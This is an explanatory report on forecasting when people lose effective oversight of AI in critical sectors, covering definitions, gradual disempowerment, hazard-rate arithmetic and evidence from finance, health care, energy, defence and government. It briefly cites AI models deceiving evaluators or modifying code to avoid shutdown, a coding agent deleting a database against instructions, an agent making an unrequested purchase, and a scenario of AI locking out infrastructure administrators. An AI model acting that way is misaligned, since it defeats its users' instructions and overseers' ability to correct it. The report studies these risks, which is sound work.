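# Forecasting the loss of human oversight to AI in critical sectors: evidence, uncertainty and calibration

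## Human oversight, its loss, and what a forecast of its timing says

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's practical ability to notice, understand, overrule and stop an AI system's decisions in time to affect the outcome. It matters most in critical sectors, those whose failure quickly endangers lives, the economy or the state: finance, health care, energy, defence and public administration. Organisations in all five already let AI systems recommend some decisions and make others. Some analysts expect that people in these sectors will eventually lose any real ability to correct AI systems, even if they keep their titles and legal powers. Forecasters who give a year or a probability for the future of AI are usually predicting a different event, such as the arrival of human-level AI or a system escaping everyone's control. Readers therefore need to know which event a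 forecast refers to before they can judge whether to believe it.

### Four abilities

Suppose an engineer in a control room supervises software that decides which power stations run in the next hour, and the software schedules a station that is down for repairs. To correct this, the engineer has to notice the bad entry among hundreds of good ones, understand enough to know that it is a mistake rather than a clever choice, have the authority and a working means to overrule the schedule, and do so before the grid runs short. If one of these four is missing, the others are of little use. For example, an engineer who spots the error twenty minutes too late has no oversight, even though she has full legal power to reverse it.

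Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list by asking what the person in charge must be like. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if that person has causal power (some available action would change the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and to know which action averts it), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two conditions roughly cover the engineer's four abilities. The other two concern the overseer's state of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) paraphrases self-control as not being tired or drunk, and fitting intentions as wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. When that happens, nobody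 is overseeing the fleet, even if the stop button works and the screen shows everything. Their account assumes that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they accept that another purpose, such as accountability, could lead to another definition.

The European Union's AI Act requires a version of the same abilities by law. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that the people in charge can monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. These abilities allow supervision during or after a decision. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires approval beforehand. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border work.

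Approval beforehand depends on the same four abilities, though it sounds stricter. It may be the only kind of oversight that helps when nobody can undo a decision, as with most uses of a weapon. But an official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and if a proper check takes ten minutes, her approval protects nobody. Supervision after the event can work better when harm is slow to arrive. For example, a tax office that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it the next month.

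Her signature is an example of nominal oversight, which exists in rules or job descriptions whether or not anyone could use it in time. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such things as a stop button that does not work or a supervisor's objections that the workplace ignores by default. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary evidence, weakens oversight less visibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra effort. The AI Act requires providers to help supervisors stay aware of this bias. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, notes that awareness is hard to enforce and finds that the Act's focus on providers does too little about causes in a system's design and the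 setting where it is used.

A country can therefore lose effective human oversight of its hospitals or its benefits office without changing its laws. Counting statutes and job titles will not show when that loss occurred.

### Losing control of a system, losing oversight of a sector

"Loss of control" is the more familiar phrase, and it usually refers to something narrower. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed attempt to grade it by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper identifies 40 scenarios in 130 works that fit at least one of four official definitions. It then takes the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage and sorts them into three grades by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

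A *deviation* does some harm, and people contain it easily. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted an entire database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and can be contained, but with difficulty. It starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, work at hospitals and ports slows drastically, and people eventually manage to pull the machines offline. The other four scenarios are *strict* loss of control, which is total and permanent and in practice means human extinction. Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the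 bounded and strict grades.

The two axes hold less information than they appear to, since Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence and used the same dollar figure for both. A more important limit for forecasts about oversight is that a footnote excludes human disempowerment from their scope because of its uncertain nature. Their scale could hardly have captured it anyway, because it measures economic loss. If nobody could correct an AI system in a hospital any more, but the system happened to make good decisions, human oversight would be lost without any economic loss, and the scale would not count this as even a deviation.

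*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. It adds a scale of warning levels, where level 0 means no signs anywhere, level 1 means signs in research settings only, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Ritika Verma, one of the scale's three creators, explains in the Institute's *Q&A* (2026) that reversibility separates level 3 from level 4. People can still change course at level 3, but that ability may begin to break down at level 4.

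Her co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the same interview that a "gradual erosion of human oversight" has already begun. That phrase describes loss of oversight, but her examples are models that deceive their evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. The Institute's seven indicators, which include scheming, deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, also describe a model's behaviour. They would not detect a loss of oversight in which people simply stopped checking the work of an obedient system.

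The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a closer term, *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In *active* loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers have mostly studied the active, unintentional kind. The 2026 edition restricts its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the subject further, to systems that seek power. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting evidence is only indirectly relevant to whether a ministry can still correct its own software.

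Loss of oversight is a lasting state in which human oversight of a sector's important decisions no longer works in practice, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone has been harmed. An AI system that resists human control could cause it, for instance by locking a hospital network's staff out for a year, and so could budget cuts. Loss of oversight also makes loss of control more dangerous, because a faulty system can do more damage in a sector that cannot correct it. Stix and colleagues call the extreme case a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permissions for a single malfunction to trigger a bounded or strict loss of control.

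### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose oversight without any AI system breaking a rule. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook, they argue, because nobody has ever seen these systems run without people.

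Human oversight starts to erode when AI can compete with human experts. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and retrain it quickly, while a human expert needs years of education. A company that insists on strict human oversight therefore works more slowly and at higher cost, and may lose its market to a rival that does not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win while the values in their output drift away from what people alone would have produced, people are already losing influence even though they still hold every job.

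Replacement comes next, and some of it begins before machines can do the work. When people and firms expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, which makes the switch more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It matters for oversight because the person best able to overrule a diagnosis is usually someone who could have made it. There are early hints that such skills fade with disuse. In one clinical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of AI support.

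Institutions then need people less. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output and pay for labour about 60%, so the economy is now largely people producing things for other people. If labour's share falls towards zero, people will also lose influence as customers, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and depend less on their taxpayers. The possibility that soldiers and officials will refuse orders restrains governments, and automated forces would remove that restraint. Culture has had a similar restraint, because ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on would not need human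 carriers to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another, such as a healthy state correcting a misaligned economy, moves the burden elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on the state and no longer fund it, so it gains leverage over them as they lose their leverage over it. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion, so human influence over the economy, culture and the state weakens together.

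How bad the end state would be depends on how far the process goes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to secure food, land or energy in an economy that does not need them. Elections might continue in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes formal authority, which can persist, from effective influence, which can vanish. It calls the loss of influence permanent only if no realistic means of restoring it remain.

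This argument rests on incentives and is supported by historical analogies. Rentier states are perhaps the best analogy, but they still need people to staff their ministries and armies, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that every historical system has depended on people. Nobody has observed the last steps, and critics dispute how likely they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, objects that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. The first steps are easier to check, because researchers can study whether firms remove human review under competitive pressure and whether the skill to review then declines.

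Gradual disempowerment is also broader than the loss of oversight in one sector, and either could happen without the other. A country's hospitals could lose all effective review of their AI systems while its voters keep the power to restore it. Clinicians could also continue to check every decision in a society where people have lost most of their economic influence.

A gradual loss of human oversight is harder to date than a sudden takeover, such as an AI system seizing a power grid, which is the most awkward difference for forecasters. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, the founding literature on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold crossed at a clear moment, while more recent work also allows for a loss that accumulates through drift and dependency. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping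 problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost. If nobody can identify that moment, the person writing the forecast question has to define it.

### A question about hospital triage

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step known as triage. Suppose that hospitals hand this sorting to AI systems. A forecaster could then ask: *by the end of 2035, will the public hospitals of a named country have acted, for twelve months in a row, on more than half of their emergency triage decisions with no clinician able to review and overturn them in time?*

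The wording deliberately leaves out whether the systems are accurate, whether patients die and whether anyone intended the change. A hospital in which a nurse does the sorting does not count, because a clinician makes the decision. Nor does a hospital in which software proposes a category and a nurse has the time, information and authority to change it. If the nurse has the authority but only four seconds per patient, the hospital counts. "Able" therefore has to be defined by a test. A regulator could devise one with simulated patients, feeding wrong categories into the system and recording how often staff correct them before the delay would have done harm. "In time" has to be defined as a number of minutes for each level of urgency.

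Small changes to the wording of a forecast change the event being forecast. If the required share of hospitals were 10% instead of half, a few regions leaving the night shift to software would be enough to meet it. A 95% threshold would require almost every hospital in the country to give up human review, including those with the most staff and the most cautious managers.

The required duration affects the forecast in a similar way. If one week were enough, the answer could be yes because hospitals let the software run unsupervised during a strike, even if human review resumed the week after. A twelve-month requirement excludes most emergencies, and meeting it suggests that hospitals have reorganised to work without review. It also means that the loss of oversight must begin by the end of 2034 for the answer to be yes by the end of 2035.

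The question does not require the loss of oversight to be hard to reverse. It would resolve yes even if a health minister could restore clinical review in the thirteenth month by issuing one order and paying for some overtime. The forecaster could add a condition that the country be unable to restore review within five years, even if its government tried, because too few clinicians still know how to do triage. That event would be much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but much harder to verify, because a judge would have to decide what a government could have done.

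The probability also depends heavily on whether the forecast covers a named country or any country. If 20 countries each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one case would be about 18%. But the chances are linked, because hospitals in different countries buy from the same suppliers and copy one another, so the true figure could be well below 18%.

If the 95% version comes true, the 50% version does too, so someone who gives the 50% version a probability of 20% can give the stricter one 20% at most. Likewise, requiring a longer duration or adding conditions about reversibility cannot raise the probability. Two analysts who say "20%" and "3%" may not disagree if one had a bad year in mind and the other a permanent change. Triage is also only one function in one sector. A yes would be strong evidence about emergency care and much weaker evidence about health care as a whole,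 and it would not show what is happening in banks or armies.

### What "20% by 2035" implies about other years

An answer of 20% to the triage question is a probability by a date, meaning the chance that the event happens before the end of 2035. It does not show how the risk is spread over the years. That requires the hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet.

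The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Counting from the end of 2026 there are nine years to the end of 2035, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of getting through all nine without the event. If *h* is the yearly hazard, then

(1 − *h*)⁹ = 0.80,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.0245, or about 2.5% a year. Other dates follow from the same number. The chance of getting through the four years to the end of 2030 is 0.9755⁴ ≈ 0.906, so the probability that the event happens by then is about 9%. The median is the date by which the probability reaches one half. At this hazard that takes 28 years, which puts the median near the end of 2054.

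A constant hazard suits events whose causes change little from year to year. It is a poor fit for a gradual process in which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, each step makes the next more likely. The twelve-month condition also moves risk out of the first year. If the hazard rises over time, the same 20% probability by the end of 2035 implies quite different dates than a constant hazard would.

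| How the yearly risk behaves | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, about 2.5% | 9% | 20% | end of 2054 |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 4% | 20% | late 2042 |
| Doubles every two years | 3% | 20% | early 2039 |
| 60% chance that it never happens; constant risk otherwise | 11% | 20% | none |

In the third row, the risk is about 0.4% in 2027 and 6.6% in 2035. The forecasts with medians of 2039 and 2054 both put the total risk up to the end of 2035 at 20%, and the 2039 forecast gives the lower risk up to the end of 2030. Even so, someone who hears only "2039" will picture a far more alarming forecast than someone who hears only "2054".

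The first three rows treat the event as certain to happen eventually, which is a strong claim to make by accident. The last row allows for it never happening. A forecaster may think that hospitals will probably never give up clinical review, because law, liability or patients' wishes will prevent it. If she gives "never" a 60% probability, the probability that the event happens by any given date cannot exceed 40%, so her forecast has no median date. She can still report a median assuming the event happens, which with these figures is the end of 2035. Quoting that date without its condition would make the most sceptical of the four forecasts look like the most urgent.

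The assumed shape of the hazard also determines how much a forecast should change if the event doesn't happen for several years. If clinicians still review triage everywhere at the end of 2030, the chance of the event by the end of 2035 falls from 20% to 12% under the constant hazard, because four of the nine years at risk have passed. Under the hazard that doubles every two years, it falls only to 17%, because most of the risk is in the later years. Two forecasters who both gave 20% in 2026 could therefore give different estimates at the end of 2030, each reasoning correctly from their original assumption.

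This arithmetic does not show whether 20% was a good estimate to begin with. Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events to which they give 20% happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and the triage question will supply only one, whatever its outcome.

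## Evidence on oversight in five critical sectors

Almost no one in finance, health care, energy, defence or public administration publishes results from tests that would settle the triage question. The available evidence covers related questions, such as how many banks use AI agents, how well doctors perform after they lose access to the software, or how long a government took to stop a faulty program. Some of it concerns automation much older than today's AI. This older evidence is useful because people have worked alongside such machines for decades, but it is little help in understanding what newer systems are changing.

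### Finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which together regulate British finance, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. Their latest report, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, came out on 26 October 2026 and drew on answers from 196 firms. Of these, 105 completed a longer questionnaire that covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act in other software.

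*How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), from the technology news site DIGIT, breaks down agent use at those 105 firms. About 80% used agents to support human decisions, and 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. Another 22% had agents that need a person's approval only for certain actions, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

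People do not necessarily review the other 98% of decisions. An agent that follows predefined rules may act thousands of times without anyone checking a single action, and almost half the firms had such agents. The percentages are also shares of firms, so a bank with one small agent counts as much as a bank with hundreds. According to the law firm summary *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (Lewis Silkin, 2026), the ten largest respondents ran 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly material, meaning most important to the business. If those ten gave their agents more freedom, the firm-level percentages might barely change.

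In the previous edition, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% in the 2026 edition is a share of firms rather than AI uses, so the two figures do not show whether autonomy changed. The regulators also caution against directly comparing the shares of respondents using AI, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, because both the respondents and the questions changed.

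Other surveys of the financial industry report very different rates of adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. Small firms adopt AI less than large ones, and the two surveys reached different mixtures of them. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had moved beyond the pilot stage with agents. The trade publication CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with "broad autonomy" in the British survey. Both figures could be accurate, since an agent can have some autonomy without having broad autonomy, for example if it reorders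 office supplies within a budget.

The British data are better evidence of whether people could notice and understand a fault, though still indirect. In 2024, 46% of firms reported only partial understanding of the AI they used, mainly because suppliers had built so much of it. By 2026, suppliers provided 53% of highly material systems, up from 35%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for these systems. Nominal oversight is close to universal in this sample, since 94% of firms had AI policies, principles or standards. But only around half reported ongoing monitoring, so perhaps half lacked one of the basic conditions for noticing a fault.

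The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also observed some firms deploying AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left staff with no clear route for challenging a decision when problems emerged. The FCA did not say how many firms did this. It intends to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. Those reports could eventually show how often staff catch a fault in time, although firms can only report the near-misses they notice.

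This evidence does not show how quickly a firm can stop a system that goes wrong. In one of the best-documented cases, which predates AI agents, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, costing the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before trading opened. Nobody acted on them, because the emails were not meant as alarms and staff did not usually read them. Knight had full authority over its software throughout, but its staff could not work out what was wrong quickly enough to use that authority.

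Regulators elsewhere mostly know less than British ones. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), describes this monitoring as at an early stage. Most supervisors who gather data on AI do so irregularly, their definitions of AI differ, and just over half publish aggregate results. Few collect data on whether similar AI models are leading firms to trade in the same direction, a risk that no single firm's overseer could see.

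### How often people let agents act without asking

The most common agents in the British survey were for office productivity and coding. For coding agents, there are records of what users do, which are more informative than their employers' reports. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study of its own products, which appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch this off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

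Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. That could be an improvement if they step in at the right moments, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors went unnoticed. The study also does not show that experience itself made people more trusting, because those who use a coding agent hundreds of times may have wanted more automation from the start and may give it different tasks.

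In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, by default on most Anthropic plans, an automated check would review actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. Anthropic says that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is true, much of the earlier approval was nominal, because people were accepting commands they should have refused.

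The change also makes the data an unreliable guide to human behaviour, because the share of sessions in which no person approves each action will now jump even if no user has become more trusting. A forecaster who extrapolated from 20% to 40% and beyond would be treating a product decision as a social trend. The users are also mostly software developers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Nurses and grid operators often cannot undo an action, so there is little reason to expect the same habits from them.

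### Health care

Few medical AI systems are allowed to make decisions alone. One exception is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to give results without a clinician's interpretation. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Patients who test negative are advised to return in twelve months, so a missed case can go unnoticed for a year. A survey that asks only whether a system has human oversight would not record that people check its positive results but not its negative ones.

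Most other medical AI advises a clinician, and no country appears to publish the share of clinical decisions that go ahead without human review. Researchers have instead studied whether clinicians keep their ability to work without the software, mostly in colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, while computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp.

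Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the fall as about 6%, but it was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

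The doctors may have come to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. But nobody assigned the two periods at random, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations: a different mix of patients, the season, or a trend that had already begun. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

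A later Norwegian trial with a better design did not find this deskilling effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate.

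This weakens the case for rapid skill loss but does not rule it out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and a decline as steep as the Polish one lies only just outside it. Each doctor performed between 69 and 312 examinations with AI, which may be too few to change long-established habits. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Some evidence even suggests the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better results in trainees' later colonoscopies, although it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

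Clinicians can also keep their skill and still fail to use it when the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The experienced group's other results show that they knew how to read the images, but they still followed the wrong suggestions about half the time.

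Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Doctors who saw language model advice containing deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw correct advice. In both studies the doctors knew that no patient would be harmed, which may have made them less careful. But the researchers also planted errors far more often than a good product would make them, and a radiologist who sees one bad suggestion in 200 has less reason to stay suspicious than one who sees three in ten. Performance in a real clinic could therefore be better or worse than in these trials.

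### Energy

Electricity grid operators automated their fastest decisions long before modern AI. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Other controls adjust the output of power stations every few seconds, and in much of the United States market software calculates a new schedule every five minutes. No human can approve each of these actions. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute. Engineers oversee the grid by setting limits in advance, watching the whole system and taking over the slower decisions.

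Grid control rooms have so far used machine learning mostly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. A bad forecast can leave too few power stations ready, but operators still have the authority to start another one. Not every automatic action on a grid is therefore evidence that people are losing oversight to AI. A more relevant change would be software that chooses which lines to disconnect or which customers to cut off, with operators who no longer understand the choice. Regulators have begun to write about such uses. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025, but such guidance does not measure how well operators catch mistakes.

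The North American blackout of August 2003 shows how an operator can lose oversight without any AI. Alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and according to the official US–Canadian investigation, nobody in its control room realized for more than an hour that its computers were malfunctioning. The operators still had the authority and the means to act but did not know they needed to, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.

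Rules for the North American grid require something close to a test of practical control. Under standard EOP-008 from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the main grid operators must be able to move to backup facilities within two hours of losing their control centre. Every year they must rehearse the move, record how long it takes and run the backup for at least two hours. Such recurring measurements of what people can do are rare in all five sectors. But the backup may run the same software as the main centre, so the exercise does not show whether operators would notice a bad schedule. Auditors check the results, but there is no public data series from which to judge a trend.

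### Defence

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from the review, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks too fast for people to handle.

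"Appropriate" could mean that a person decides on each target, or that a person decides to let a weapon search a stretch of sea for an hour. Both could comply with the directive, but only the first gives anyone a chance to correct a mistake about a particular target. So although the directive is good evidence of who must sign, it is weak evidence of what they could prevent.

In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as an incoming missile. The human operators supervising the battery could have withheld fire, but British investigators found that the operators had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. By the definition used here, their oversight was largely nominal.

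Governments have made more explicit promises about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This second statement includes China but covers only the decision itself, so a president could make it in person while relying on an AI system's warning of an attack, with only minutes to question the warning. Neither statement set up a way to check compliance.

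Outsiders have almost no figures on human oversight of military AI. Armed forces do not publish the share of attacks that a person approved individually, how long that person had to decide, or how often they rejected the machine's choice. Because of this secrecy, oversight could probably deteriorate for years before any forecaster outside government found out.

### Public administration

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated government decisions, and it involved no AI. From 2015, the government tried to find people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing the income they had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If someone did not supply further evidence, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second.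 The software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. She would then appear to have hidden income, and the government would demand money back even though she had reported everything correctly.

Staff had used averages before, but they usually made further enquiries as well. The automated version, which the government launched at full scale in September 2016, removed most of this manual work, and reviews rose from around 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

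People noticed the error early. A Royal Commission that reported in 2023 found internal legal advice against the method dating back to 2014. By January 2017 the complaints had reached the national press, and in March a member of an administrative tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, about 38 months after the full launch and shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. It announced refunds in May 2020, about 44 months after the launch. In 2021 the court put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people, of which the government had collected A$751 million.

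In this case it took months to detect the fault and years to correct it. The people who understood the problem had no power to stop the scheme, and those with the power did not use it. A test of whether case workers spot errors would not have revealed this failure, because many of them did spot errors. Measuring oversight in a ministry also requires recording the time between the first valid objection and the end of the practice.

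Robodebt is famous because it went so badly, so it cannot show how often automated decisions fail or how long a typical correction takes. Governments publish some routine information, such as US federal agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses, but these inventories list systems and their purposes, not how many decisions officials overturned. Appeal statistics are hard to interpret because people who do not understand a decision are less likely to appeal against it. A low number of successful appeals can mean either that the system is accurate or that people harmed by wrong decisions have given up.

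### A legal duty with a later start

The EU's AI Act will eventually require human oversight for several of these uses. Article 14 sets design rules, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as banks and hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes software that assesses creditworthiness, decides on public benefits, sorts emergency patients or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. Systems used only for military purposes fall outside the Act.

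These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Article 14 therefore does not yet apply to most of the European systems in these sectors.

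The postponement gives firms more time to build their work around systems that weren't designed for effective oversight, and such arrangements can be expensive to undo. It also delays any evidence that enforcement would produce. That evidence may be modest anyway, because neither article requires anyone to publish how often overseers catch errors. A forecaster who sees full compliance in 2029 will know that trained overseers are in place, but not whether their oversight works.

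### Why adoption figures cannot stand in for a measure of oversight

None of the five sectors has a public, repeated measure of whether oversight works. The British finance surveys come closest to a regular series, but they record only firms' AI use and policies. The North American grid exercises measure a real ability, but not oversight of AI. In colonoscopy, Norway's national quality registry already collects the detection rates that Pedersen and colleagues used, so it could in principle report each year how well doctors perform without AI. Those reports would show only whether doctors still have the skill to disagree with the software.

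More use of AI does not necessarily mean less oversight, so adoption is a poor substitute for measuring oversight. Suppose two banks use AI to recommend a decision on every loan, and an officer must approve each recommendation. An auditor secretly plants 100 wrong recommendations at each bank. Officers at the first bank catch 85, while those at the second, who have a minute per case, catch 10. In a survey, both banks would report AI that supports human decisions. If the second bank then let the software decide most cases alone and gave its officers time to study the most doubtful ones, they might catch 40. In the survey, the bank would report more AI autonomy, even though oversight had improved.

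Oversight can also fade while adoption stays the same, as experienced staff retire or people get used to software that is nearly always right. Adoption figures become even less informative about oversight as they approach 100%. In the detailed British survey, 80% of firms already have agents and another 14% plan to introduce them within a year, so that figure will soon have almost no room to rise, however much oversight changes.

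The auditor's method is practical, and airports already use a version of it. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A bank or hospital could plant errors in the same way and record how many of the errors staff noticed, how many they overruled and how long that took. To show a trend, it would have to repeat the test with errors of similar difficulty and frequency, and publish the results. For now, forecasters have only the evidence below.

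| Sector | Measure | Value and date | Trend | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | UK firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% of 105 firms, 2026 | None; the 2024 survey counted AI uses instead of firms | Share of decisions without prior review; time needed to stop or reverse them |
| Health care | Detection in colonoscopy without AI, after a period of using it | Poland: down from 28.4% to 22.4%, published 2025. Norway: no significant change, 2026 | Studies conflict | Yearly data; skills in other specialties |
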